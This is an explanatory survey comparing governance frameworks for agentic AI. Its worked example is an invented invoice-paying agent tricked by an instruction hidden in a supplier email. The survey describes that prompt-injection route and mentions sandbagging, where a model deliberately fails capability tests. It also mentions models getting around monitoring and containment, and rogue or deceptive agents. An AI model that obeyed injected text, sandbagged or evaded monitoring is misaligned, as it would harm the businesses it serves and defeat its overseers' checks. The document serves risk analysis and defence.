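# Governance frameworks for agentic AI: capability, threat-modelling, identity, runtime and lifecycle approaches compared

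## What agentic AI systems are and what a governance framework does

An agentic AI system, or agent, is an AI model with software and tools that let it plan and carry out actions towards a goal with limited supervision. A tool here means any program, interface or data source that the agent can call, such as a search engine, a database or a payment service. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops voluntary standards and guidance for AI, describes agents as AI "capable of autonomous actions" in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. Partnership on AI's *AI Agents & Global Governance* contrasts agents with chatbots and adds that the abilities that make agents useful can also make them difficult to predict or control.

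A governance framework is a set of rules, roles, processes or technical controls meant to keep a system's risks acceptable and make someone accountable for it. Governments, standards bodies, companies and academic researchers have all written frameworks for agents or extended older ones to cover them. These frameworks are hard to compare, partly because the term covers things as different as a European regulation and a software design.

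### How an agent works

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces agentic AI to a model that Rao and Georgeff published in 1995, in which a program has beliefs about the world, desires about outcomes and intentions it commits to. In the new systems, a language model now does the reasoning in ordinary language, and an interface to tools lets the system act.

Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, divide a single agent into a language model, its tools, the instructions that set its role and limits, and a memory that carries information forward. Ordinary software ties these together and runs them in a loop:

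1. The software gives the model its instructions, the task, and whatever material bears on it, such as an email or a web page.
2. The model produces text that names a tool and the inputs for it.
3. The software calls the tool, and something happens: a search runs, a file changes, money moves.
4. The software adds the tool's result to the material, and the model reads everything again and chooses the next step, until it reports that the task is complete or something stops it.

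The model produces only text. The surrounding software turns that text into an action, so a developer can put a check between the model's choice of a tool and the call to that tool.

### An illustration: the accounts-payable agent

In an invented example, a company uses an agent to pay its bills. The agent reads emails from suppliers, looks up purchase orders and releases payments of up to $5,000; larger payments need a person's approval. A supplier's email arrives with an invoice for $4,800 and a hidden instruction to pay it into a new bank account. A person reading the email would not see the instruction, but the software passes it to the model with the rest of the message.

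On the first turn of the loop, the model reads the email and calls the purchase-order tool. If the order is genuine and the amount matches, the result contains no warning about the account. On the next turn, the model calls the payment tool with the new account number. The sum is $200 under the limit, so the approval rule does not apply. Each step uses a tool that the company gave the agent for this kind of work. An agent could be deceived this way, though whether a particular one would be depends on its model and safeguards.

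### Why rules written for text fit agents badly

Rules for systems that only produce text can rely on a person to review the output before anyone acts on it. If a chatbot drafts a foolish payment instruction, a clerk can discard it. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) says that existing governance frameworks were designed for systems whose outputs human operators review, whereas agents take sequences of consequential actions on their own. Huxiu's *从管模型到管行为* (2026), a Chinese account of Signé and Yee Amezaga's *Shaping global governance of AI agents*, describes a shift from asking what the model said to asking what the system did, what permitted it, and who answers for it.

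A check on an agent's final output can come after the agent's actions have taken effect. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) raise this objection to the common practice of building the agent first and adding a filter near the end. In the accounts-payable case, the money would already be in the wrong account when such a filter examined the agent's polite and accurate message that it had paid the invoice.

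A conventional program follows paths that its programmers wrote, while an agent works out part of its path as it runs. Sharma and Shah give the example of a request to "investigate the failed deployment", meaning to find out why new software did not start properly. To answer what sounds like a request for an explanation, the agent may read files, start processes, open network connections, use credentials and change configurations. Testers can try many such paths before release but not all of them, so *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues for governing agents while they run as well as when developers design them. Both works argue from the structure of agents, and neither reports an experiment that measures how much harm checks at runtime prevent.

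The accounts-payable case is also possible because outside text can steer an agent. The model reads the company's instructions and a stranger's email as one body of text, and it has no reliable way to tell which sentences carry authority. Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads that the agent treats as an instruction. The hidden text in the email is one example, and Khoo and colleagues list malicious websites as another route for agents that can browse the internet. Prompt injection also works on chatbots, where it usually produces a bad answer, but in this case it triggers a payment. Khoo and colleagues also cite three studies from 2025 as evidence that agents are more prone to unsafe behaviour than the models inside them.

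Timing explains some of the mismatch. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) finds that legislators and standards bodies finished every binding governance framework before agents emerged or while they were emerging. It estimates that agents rose in roughly eighteen months, while a framework takes several years to make. Older rules can still be useful. A general duty of human oversight, for example, can apply to an agent as well as to a chatbot, but someone has to work out what that duty requires when the agent acts faster than a person can read.

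### Controls, privileges and what remains

A control is a specific measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. The company's $5,000 limit reduces severity by capping what one wrong payment can cost. A rule that the agent may pay only into accounts already on file would reduce likelihood. Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has applied its controls, and Khoo and colleagues expect it to stay significant for agents even with several controls in place. The invented company's residual risk is larger than it looks because the limit applies to each payment separately. Ten emails like the one described could cost the company $48,000 without a person approving any of the payments.

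Security engineers have long followed the rule of least privilege, which gives a party only the access its current task needs. An agent that pays regular suppliers needs to read purchase orders and send money to known accounts. It seldom needs the power to pay an account that nobody at the company has seen, but the company in the illustration gave it that power, probably without noticing.

Applying the rule to an agent requires knowing which agent is acting and for whom. An agent identity is a verifiable record that distinguishes one agent from other agents and from the people it acts for. Authorisation is the decision on whether an identified party may take a given action on a given resource. Delegation is when a person or an agent passes limited authority to another agent. The fraud can still succeed when identity, authorisation and delegation all work correctly, because the sender of the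 email, who has no right to move the company's money, tricks the agent into using its legitimate authority to do so. Engineers call a program that is tricked in this way a confused deputy.

### Four kinds of document with one name

Software developers call the code libraries they use to build agents, such as OpenAI's Agents SDK, "frameworks". These libraries are not governance frameworks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* compares them by their built-in controls, because a company has to build whatever controls its library lacks. Four kinds of document are called governance frameworks, and the practical differences between them are who issues them and what happens to an organisation that ignores them.

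Binding law creates duties that a regulator or a court can enforce. The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sorts AI systems by risk and sets requirements accordingly, including human oversight.

Voluntary management standards describe how an organisation should manage its work, and the organisation chooses whether to adopt them. ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2023, sets out a management system for AI that an outside auditor can certify. If a customer insists on the certificate, the organisation has less freedom to decline.

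Official guidance comes from governments or international bodies, and there is no penalty for not following it. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST is now revising, offers organisations a voluntary way to handle AI risk under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. The OECD AI Principles are a non-binding statement of shared values from an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes them as background to the European, ISO and NIST documents. Guidance specifically for agents is newer. Singapore's government released its framework in January 2026, according to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026).

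Technical designs describe how to build or run a system so that it stays within set limits. Sharma and Shah's proposed operating architecture is an example. Khoo and colleagues' framework is close to a technical design, but it also gives an organisation a procedure for identifying and assessing risks. Technical designs are voluntary, and the only good reason to follow one is evidence that it works.

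These documents serve different purposes, and some critics fault one kind for not doing the job of another. Quessadda-Vial (2026), in *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)*, observes that the EU, ISO, NIST and OECD documents set objectives and processes but deliberately leave the implementation open. Khoo and colleagues consider the lack of specific technical measures in the EU and NIST texts a gap. A company applying a requirement for human oversight still has to decide for itself whether a $4,800 payment to a new account needs a person's approval.

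Even specialists can mistake voluntary guidance for binding requirements. NIST's profile for generative AI mandates nothing, because it is a companion to a framework that NIST describes as voluntary. Yet *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of security threats and defences, says the profile "mandates" continuous asset discovery and automated testing by simulated attack.

### "AI" and "SI" in US documents

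On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The order, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines SI as the technologies that the existing statutory definition of AI already covers, and it does not require agencies to alter earlier regulations, contracts or historical documents. A legal analysis, Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, concludes that the order changes the terminology but not the scope of the law. The scope could still change, because the order gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new statutory definition.

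NIST has already begun to replace the term "AI" with "SI". Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its project on how agents prove who they are refers to "SI agents", as Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports. In these documents SI means AI, not a system far more capable than any human, which is what "superintelligence" means in most other writing.

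### What the five approaches govern

The proposals for governing agents fall into five approaches, and several of them can appear in one document.

- Capability-based approaches govern what an agent can do with its tools, or what the model inside it is able to do, and demand stronger safeguards as that grows.
- Threat modelling governs the ways a system could go wrong, by setting out who or what could cause each failure and by what route.
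- Identity and authorisation approaches govern whose authority an agent acts on and how far that authority reaches.
- Runtime enforcement governs single actions, which software checks against rules while the agent runs and then allows, changes, holds or blocks.
- Lifecycle governance assigns duties, checks and records to each stage of a system's life, from design to retirement.

A company can use all five approaches at once, and they depend on each other to some extent. For example, *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) describes how standards and threat models establish what an organisation should control, but the software that runs the agent still has to determine how the controls combine when several apply to the same action.

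### What authors mean by "fragmented"

Many authors call this field fragmented, but they mean different things by it. Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026), in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, apply the word to AI governance worldwide, which is divided among many national and international instruments. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* describes fragmentation within a single organisation. The security team adopts ISO/IEC 42001 as an extension of the information-security standard it already follows, the engineers use the NIST framework, and the lawyers read the EU AI Act on their own. The organisation ends up with separate AI system inventories, risk registers and monitoring reports.

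Sharma and Shah use the phrase "fragmented in responsibility" in a more technical sense to describe the ecosystem. One product runs the agent's loop, another collects its logs and a third enforces some of the rules, but no shared design connects a person's original request to the final effect. They do not fault the products, which were developed independently. Quessadda-Vial describes configuration as scattered, because each code library uses its own format to record which models, prompts and tools make up an agent.

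*Governance by Design* (2026) makes a related complaint, that the main existing frameworks would not form a complete architecture even if everyone implemented all of them in full. But it is about societies of agents spread across the internet, which are much harder to govern than one company's accounts department, so the remedies differ. A crosswalk, a table that matches one framework's requirements to another's, could spare a company from keeping duplicate risk registers, but it would not connect the agent's logs to the software that releases the payments.

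## Controls set by what an agent or a model can do

"Capability" has two meanings in capability-based approaches, which lead to different methods. A system capability is a kind of action an agent can take with its tools, such as running code or making payments. A model capability is what the agent's underlying AI model can do in tests, regardless of which tools a developer later attaches to it.

If the company in the accounts-payable example removes the payment tool, its agent loses a system capability but the model is unchanged. Switching to a stronger model doesn't add to the agent's possible actions, but the agent may perform them better or use them in ways nobody planned. Companies that deploy agents mostly work with system capabilities because they choose the tools. Testing model capabilities is mainly the job of the few companies that train the most advanced models.

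### Listing an agent's actions: the ARC framework

The Agentic Risk & Capability (ARC) framework, from the Singapore government's technology agency, GovTech, focuses on what a system can do. Khoo and colleagues designed it for a central governance team that oversees too many agents to keep writing an in-depth assessment of each. They chose to analyse actions rather than individual tools because tools are a poor guide to risk. Several competing search services give an agent the same capability, and a single connector to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, lets it both read and change code. Rules for every tool would also go out of date quickly.

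An assessment starts with an inventory of the agent's components, design and capabilities. The components are the model, tools, instructions and memory. The design covers how several agents connect, which roles and permissions each one has, and what the monitoring records. The capabilities come from a list of thirteen. The three cognitive ones are planning, delegating to other agents and choosing tools. Seven involve interacting with people and outside systems, including business transactions, internet search and official communication. The last three are running code, managing files and data, and managing computer systems. The cognitive capabilities fit the definition loosely, because planning is closer to a skill of the model than to an action on the outside world.

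The team then asks how each element could fail and what harm would follow. ARC lists three failure modes: the agent may fail by itself, through poor performance or by pursuing something its users did not intend; an outsider may manipulate it; or a tool or resource may malfunction. The resulting harm, which ARC calls a hazard, falls into one or more of nine categories. Four cover security hazards, such as damage to data or misuse of access rights, and five cover safety hazards, such as illegal activity or the spread of false information.

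Each risk combines an element, a failure mode and at least one hazard. Internet search, for example, exposes an agent to manipulation through malicious websites, which can lead to any of the nine hazards. Some combinations make no sense, and Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that research or a real case supports. A register then lists each risk with recommended controls. GovTech Singapore's *Interactive Risk Register* contains 46 risks and 88 controls. In the version printed with the paper, 18 of the 46 risks come from components and design, so they can arise in any agent, and the other 28 apply only to agents with the matching capability.

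The organisation scores every applicable risk from 1 to 5 for impact and again for likelihood. The scores depend on context, since an invented fact does less damage in advertising copy than in a legal document. The organisation also sets a relevance threshold, a minimum score on each scale, based on how much risk it will accept. A risk that reaches both minimums is relevant and needs controls. The team can set the rest aside.

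Controls have three levels. An organisation must adopt a "cardinal" control as it stands and should adopt or meaningfully adapt a "standard" one. "Best practice" controls are for high-risk systems. The team then judges the residual risk and adds measures if it considers the risk unacceptable. Khoo and colleagues give two common reasons why some risk remains. A filter trained on past attacks may miss a new one, and two capabilities may together create a danger that neither creates alone.

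GovTech Singapore's *For Governance Teams* sets out six phases for adopting ARC over 6 to 12 months, during which a team adapts the capability list, the register and the controls to its own organisation. *ARCvisor* (2025) describes a software tool for the assessment, designed to leave decisions to people so that someone remains accountable for them. ARC also has some official standing, since Singapore's national framework for agents refers readers to it for sample controls, according to Apolitical's *Singapore’s governance framework for agentic AI*.

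### Two hypothetical agents

Khoo and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on two invented systems. The Researcher takes a question, plans its work, searches the web and writes a report. The Vibe Coder builds a web application from a plain-language description and puts it on a test server for the user to try.

| | Researcher | Vibe Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 3 | 7 |
| Applicable risks | 38 | 48 |
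| Minimum impact score | 3 | 3 |
| Minimum likelihood score | 4 | 3 |
| Relevant risks | 10 | 25 |

The Researcher's 10 relevant risks lead to 17 controls. Khoo and colleagues say only that the number is much higher for the Vibe Coder.

The Vibe Coder can do more, but its imaginary owner is also more cautious and treats a likelihood of 3 as high enough. The comparison therefore mixes two causes, as Khoo and colleagues acknowledge. The published scores only partly show how much the lower threshold matters. Applying it to the Researcher would add no risks, because the only one with a likelihood of exactly 3, the repetition of personal information, scores 2 for impact. The threshold could therefore affect the comparison only by adding risks for the Vibe Coder. The paper gives detailed scores for only one of the Vibe Coder's risks, the deletion of database tables or files, which scores 3 for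 impact and 4 for likelihood and would pass either threshold.

The totals also don't match the register, which ends at risk 46. The Vibe Coder supposedly has 48 applicable risks, and the Researcher's relevant risks include numbers 53 and 54. Matching each agent's capabilities to the printed register gives about 28 and 37 applicable risks, counting the risks of generating bad content for both. The Researcher's detailed assessment marks 9 risks as relevant instead of 10. It also scores one risk twice (missing records of the agent's decisions), with an impact of 1 and then 2. The examples probably refer to an earlier, longer register. Khoo and colleagues kept the same totals in the 2026 conference version.

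The procedure is still valid despite the mismatch, but an organisation should not use the totals as benchmarks. The lack of testing matters more. Both systems are hypothetical, and Khoo and colleagues leave empirical validation of the risks and controls to future work. Their examples show that a team can follow the steps, but nobody has yet shown that an agent with those 17 controls causes less harm than one without them.

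### Testing the model: capability thresholds

A developer can test a model before anyone builds an agent around it. A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a developer has said stronger safeguards must apply. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research).

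OpenAI tracks a capability area only if it meets five conditions. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible route to harm. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be harm that people could not already cause with older tools, and it must either happen at once or be impossible to remedy.

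Each area has two thresholds. A model reaches High when it could significantly increase an existing danger, and OpenAI then requires safeguards before release. It reaches Critical when it could create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development too, even if it plans no release. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if, with tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from a general goal. Because the definition includes tools, testing the model partly means testing a system.

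The rule for Critical requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI confirmed the designation in *Path to Astra* on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI could continue only if it had already specified safeguards that met the Critical standard, and OpenAI itself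 judges whether it has.

That discretion was a concern from the beginning. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, credits the new version with clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together. But it objects that the sections on safeguards do not state a level of assurance, meaning how sure OpenAI must be that they work, and concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment". The objection seems right on that point, because a threshold fixes only when a duty begins, and without a level of assurance an outsider cannot tell when the company has met it.

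Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* uses a similar method, and its history shows how easily a developer can loosen its own rule. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, but version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's response to a worrying test result now depends partly on its competitors' progress, which tests of its own model can't measure.

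Law may make such promises harder to withdraw. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation, but the new document also has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, which were not among the three areas of 2025.

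ARC's register includes the risk that a model is too weak to follow instructions or notice danger, whereas capability thresholds apply to models strong enough to be dangerous. Thresholds offer little to the company with the accounts-payable agent, because a $4,800 fraud is far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm and the model needs no exceptional ability to send money to the wrong account.

### Scales for autonomy and authority

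Both methods rely on yes-or-no tests, such as whether an agent can make payments or whether a model has crossed a threshold. Other researchers prefer graded scales, arguing that two agents with the same tools can differ greatly in how much supervision they receive and how much damage they can do.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) profile an agent by four properties: autonomy, efficacy (its power to affect its environment), goal complexity and generality. Their autonomy scale adapts the six levels engineers use for self-driving cars. At A.0 the system can act only as its user dictates. At A.3 it does most tasks alone but needs a person's input for critical decisions. At A.4 it does everything alone in certain circumstances, and a person oversees it otherwise. At A.5 it needs no oversight, which they consider undesirable unless the system's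 effects, aims and abilities are all tightly limited. The accounts-payable agent is roughly at A.4, since it works alone below $5,000.

The efficacy score combines how much an agent can change with where it acts. The environment may be simulated, physical, or "mediated", where the agent affects the world only through people. An agent with limited powers in a physical environment gets E.3, the same score as an agent with intermediate powers in a mediated one. The payment agent is hard to place because its environment is not a simulation, no person has to carry out its decisions, and it touches no physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel clearly mean to cover financial agents, though, because they introduce efficacy by contrasting an AI that recommends trades with one that executes transactions worth millions. They call the matrix a heuristic and suggest that it could be improved by adding speed,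 scale and reversibility, all of which would matter for payments.

Goal complexity ranges from a single goal that the agent pursues directly to goals that it generates for itself. Paying an invoice is near the bottom of this range because it involves one goal and a short sequence of steps. The resulting profile combines a simple goal and a narrow job with high autonomy and a real effect on the company's money, and a single risk grade would not show these differences.

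In *Towards Adaptive Categories*, Engin and Hand (2025) focus more on how a system's position changes over time. Their "dimensional governance" tracks decision authority (who makes the decision), process autonomy (how far the system runs without human intervention) and accountability (who is responsible for the outcome). They cite credit-scoring programs that lenders classified as decision support. The programs gained authority in practice as human reviewers increasingly deferred to them, but their official category stayed the same.

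Engin and Hand give four examples of points where oversight should change:

- People can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples or statistics.
- Looking inside the system no longer explains enough, so reviewers have to judge its results.
- The system stops recommending and starts deciding.
- Several systems begin to produce collective behaviour that nobody can see by watching one of them.

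A clerk might check every payment in the agent's first month but only one in fifty by its sixth. Under Engin and Hand's scheme, the company should notice this change and introduce statistical audits and better handling of unusual cases. It would not need to revise its ARC inventory, because the agent's capabilities have not changed. Engin and Hand would keep fixed categories, such as the EU AI Act's risk tiers, as a baseline and use their dimensions to adjust oversight within each tier.

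*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), which concerns supply chains, warns against treating delegated decision authority as autonomy. An agent that scans transactions all night without supervision has high autonomy, but it has little authority if it can only flag suspected fraud for a person to review. Engin and Hand use a similar example and add that the program would need much stronger safeguards if it could decline transactions by itself.

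*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) argues that developers should settle these matters before they build anything. It criticises developers for burying decisions about authority in prompts, tool settings and runtime rules. The first document it proposes, an Agency Justification Record, helps a team decide whether it needs an agent at all. The second, an Agentic Delegation Policy, specifies the agent's purpose, authority, information, coordination, assurance and evolution, and divides its authority into tiers. An Agency Justification Record might have changed the accounts-payable case, because a conventional program can match routine invoices to orders and pay accounts already on file.

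### The measurement objection

Khoo and colleagues find dimensional governance appealing as a concept but doubt that it can be used in practice, because it requires quantifying authority, autonomy and accountability accurately and setting the right thresholds. They consider both difficult.

Engin and Hand anticipate the objection and reply that governments already make decisions using constructed measures such as gross domestic product, which statisticians assemble from many components rather than observe directly. They suggest components for each of their dimensions. For autonomy, an organisation could measure the proportion of decisions that an agent makes without approval. For authority, a hospital could record how often doctors override a diagnostic system. They concede that validated measures have yet to be developed, but regard this as a matter of refinement.

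The reply shows that abstract things can be measured, but not that these particular measures track risk. An override rate, for instance, could fall because the system has improved or because the doctors have stopped checking its output, and these call for opposite responses. An organisation could still use the rate as a prompt to investigate, but it would be a weak basis for a legal duty until someone has compared it with actual outcomes.

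Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also acknowledge that the field has no standard way to measure an agent's autonomy. Their candidate measures for the other properties include, for goal complexity, how long people typically take to do the tasks that an agent can reliably complete and, for efficacy, "empowerment", a number between 0 and 1 for how far an agent's actions can influence what it later perceives. They suggest that empowerment scores below about 0.33 indicate limited impact and scores from about 0.67 indicate comprehensive impact. It is plausible to calculate empowerment in a small simulated world, but much harder for an agent that can use email.

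Even good measurements would not settle which controls to use. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) observes that agent profiles need to be mapped to controls that an organisation can implement. The company can learn from a level of A.4 that its agent is fairly independent, but not whether to restrict the agent's payments to accounts on file.

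The objection also applies to the methods with clearer boundaries. ARC's inventory is easy to check, because a developer can see whether an agent has a payment tool, but the scores for impact and likelihood are judgements, as the risk with two different scores illustrates. Capability thresholds depend on tests that a model might deliberately fail, a behaviour known as sandbagging. If OpenAI suspects sandbagging, it looks for a way of testing that overcomes it, or assumes a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. ARC's first step has the advantage of not needing a number, but from the second step on, ARC relies on the same kind of expert judgement as the other methods.

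### ARC applied to the accounts-payable agent

On ARC's list, the accounts-payable agent has at least four capabilities: business transactions, file and data management (it looks up purchase orders), tool use (it chooses among several tools) and natural-language communication. The table lists the controls in the register most directly relevant to the fraudulent invoice, with an estimate of what each would do.

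| Risk | Recommended control | Level | Likely effect on the fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in files or data | Refuse outside files until a scan finds no threat | Cardinal | Small, if the scan looks only for malicious software |
| Untrusted text among the model's instructions | Mark the text off and tell the model to treat it as data | Cardinal | Uncertain, because the model may still obey it |
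| Wrong use of a tool | A person confirms high-impact or irreversible actions | Cardinal | Depends on whether $4,800 counts as high-impact |
| Unauthorised transactions | The user confirms every transaction | Standard | Stops it if the user notices the new account |
| Unauthorised transactions | The agent only proposes payments and a separate controller executes them | Standard | Stops it if the controller accepts only accounts on file |
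| Unauthorised transactions | Confirmation through another channel when there are warning signs | Best practice | Stops it if a new account is a warning sign |
| Unauthorised transactions | Fraud detection on proposed payments | Best practice | May catch it |

The separate controller looks like the best choice for this company. It can be an ordinary program with a fixed rule, so it won't follow instructions hidden in an email. But the rule about accounts on file is the company's own addition, and a controller that checked only the amount would pay the $4,800.

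None of the four controls for unauthorised transactions is cardinal. Two are standard, and the company should adopt or adapt them. Its existing rule that a person approves payments above $5,000 is arguably an adaptation of the first, but the fraud succeeds under that rule. However, a cardinal control for tool misuse requires confirmation of high-impact or irreversible actions, so a team that applied it strictly could arrive at the right safeguard.

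The register also defines an unauthorised transaction as one outside the organisation's approval thresholds, roles or limits. The payment to the fraudster is within all of them, so a developer who reads the definition literally could conclude that this risk does not cover it. The developer would then have to find the danger under the risk of hidden instructions in data instead.

The company could also miss the risk of unauthorised payments when scoring it. Suppose it gives the risk an impact of 3, because each payment can cost at most $5,000, and a likelihood of 3. The risk is relevant and the controls apply under the Vibe Coder's thresholds, but the company can set the risk aside under the Researcher's. The impact score also covers only one payment, not a series.

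### What a list of capabilities leaves out

The fraud requires an agent that can both read suppliers' emails and make payments. If the agent could not pay, it would at worst give a clerk bad advice, and if it read only the company's own records, it would never see the stranger's instruction. Each capability risk in ARC's register starts from a single capability. Khoo and colleagues leave combinations to the assessment of residual risk and give no procedure for finding them.

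For each pair of an agent's capabilities, a team could ask whether something that enters through one could cause harm through the other. This basic procedure would not be difficult, because thirteen capabilities form 78 pairs and an agent with four of them has only six. The number of combinations grows quickly when larger groups of capabilities are included, and grows further in systems of several agents.

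The *Preparedness Framework* addresses one combination of capabilities, advanced cyber skills and the ability to pursue a long series of actions without direction. OpenAI notes that a model with both might get around the company's monitoring and containment, which would weaken its protection against every other risk. It therefore requires a report on safeguards against misaligned behaviour for such a model.

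Capability lists have other limits. They describe an agent on the day of the assessment, and a later change to a tool may add an action that nobody declares. They record that an agent can make payments but not whose request it is carrying out. By checking pairs of capabilities, the company would have found the link between its inbox and its bank account, but not who might exploit it or what an attacker could learn about the $5,000 limit before writing the email.

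## Threat modelling for agents

A threat model adds what a list of capabilities leaves out: who or what could make a system fail, and by what route.

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) is a guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes free security advice. It organises threat modelling around four questions: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the result is good enough. Security engineers usually work through them in six steps:

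1. Draw the system's parts and the data that flows between them.
2. Mark the trust boundaries, which are the places where data or requests pass between parts that the team trusts to different degrees.
3. List the threats at each crossing.
4. Rank the threats by likelihood and harm.
5. Choose controls, which security engineers call mitigations in this context.
6. Test the mitigations, and start again when the system changes.

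### STRIDE and what it lacks

Many teams use STRIDE, a general method from Microsoft, to list threats. It stands for six categories: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering (changing data without permission), repudiation (denying an action that no record can prove), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one should not have). The team considers all six at every trust boundary.

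Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, calls STRIDE a good starting point but finds several gaps in its coverage of agents. It has no category for attacks on machine learning itself, such as planting false examples in a model's training data. It is also poorly suited to agents whose behaviour is hard to predict, and it does not explicitly cover interactions between agents. Huang reviews five other general methods and finds similar gaps. PASTA, for example, has seven stages and emphasises the attacker's point of view, but it lacks detailed guidance on weaknesses specific to AI. Huang was introducing his own method, so he had a reason to stress the gaps.

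STRIDE can describe the fraudulent invoice as an elevation of privilege, because a stranger gains the agent's power to pay. But it does little to help a developer notice the problem. Engineers usually look for elevation of privilege where an access check is missing or broken, and here every check works. To spot the threat, the team would already have to know that a language model can treat the text of an email as an instruction.

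### OWASP's lists of threats

OWASP published *Agentic AI* in February 2025, and the December 2025 revision covers 17 threats. A developer answers six yes-or-no questions about an agent, and each "yes" adds a group of threats to consider. The last column of this table gives the likely answers for the accounts-payable agent.

| Question | Threats to consider if the answer is yes | Accounts-payable agent |
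|---|---|---|
| Does the agent work out its own steps? | Manipulated goals; misaligned or deceptive behaviour; untraceable actions | Yes |
| Does it rely on stored memory? | Poisoned memory; false information that builds on itself | No, if it keeps nothing between invoices |
| Does it use tools or outside systems? | Tool misuse; misused privileges; overload; hostile code; abuse of the protocols that connect agents and tools; compromised components | Yes |
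| Does it rely on authentication? | Impersonation | Yes |
| Does it need people? | Overwhelmed reviewers; manipulated users | Yes, above $5,000 |
| Does it work with other agents? | Poisoned messages; attacks on delegation; rogue agents | No |

For each threat, the developer gets a description, attack scenarios and a "playbook" of measures to prevent, detect and respond to it. The accounts-payable agent ends up with 12 of the 17 threats. This agent cannot run code, but hostile code is still one of the 12 because a single question covers every kind of tool.

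The fraudulent invoice counts as tool misuse, which OWASP defines as deceiving an agent into abusing its tools while it stays within its permissions. This definition fits the case better than ARC's risk register, where a payment within the company's limits is not "unauthorised". OWASP also describes a similar fraud, in which hidden instructions make an AI office assistant show the attacker's bank details in place of a supplier's. It classes this as human manipulation because an employee then makes the payment.

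About 40 people contributed to the document, most of them from technology and security companies, and the reviewers included staff of NIST and the Alan Turing Institute. The contributors drew on earlier lists from NIST, industry and academic research. A few of the scenarios are real incidents, but the contributors selected the threats by expert judgement, not by counting attacks, so a company cannot use the document to find out which threats are most common.

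A shorter list followed. Security Boulevard's *OWASP Project Publishes List of Top Ten AI Agent Threats* (2025) reported its announcement at Black Hat Europe, a security conference, in December 2025. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications consists of:

- agent goal hijack
- tool misuse and exploitation
- identity and privilege abuse
- agentic supply chain vulnerabilities
- unexpected code execution
- memory and context poisoning
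- insecure communication between agents
- cascading failures
- exploitation of people's trust in agents
- rogue agents

A developer can use the Top 10 as a checklist without first describing the system. OWASP credits more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners with helping to compile it. OWASP (2025) revised a public draft after comments from reviewers, including a national cybersecurity agency. OWASP also has a scoring project with its own list of ten core risks, ordered by experts' judgement of severity and starting with risks such as tool misuse and access control violations. A general ranking can suggest where to look first, but a company still has to rank the threats to its own system, since the harm depends on what its agent can reach.

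### MAESTRO, layer by layer

Huang introduced the MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) method in February 2025 on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The user divides the system into seven layers and describes the agents' capabilities, goals and interactions. The user then goes through Huang's list of threats for each layer, looks for threats that cross layers, and scores each threat by likelihood and impact. The result is a ranked list of threats with a plan for mitigation and monitoring.

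| Layer | Counterpart in the accounts-payable agent | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model | A hidden trigger makes the model misbehave |
| 2. Data operations | Purchase orders and supplier records | Someone alters data that the agent relies on |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The code library that runs the loop | The library contains malicious code |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The servers | An intruder moves from one part of the system to another |
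| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests and logs | False data hides an incident from the security team |
| 6. Security and compliance | Any AI tools that guard the company's systems | An attacker evades or takes over a security agent |
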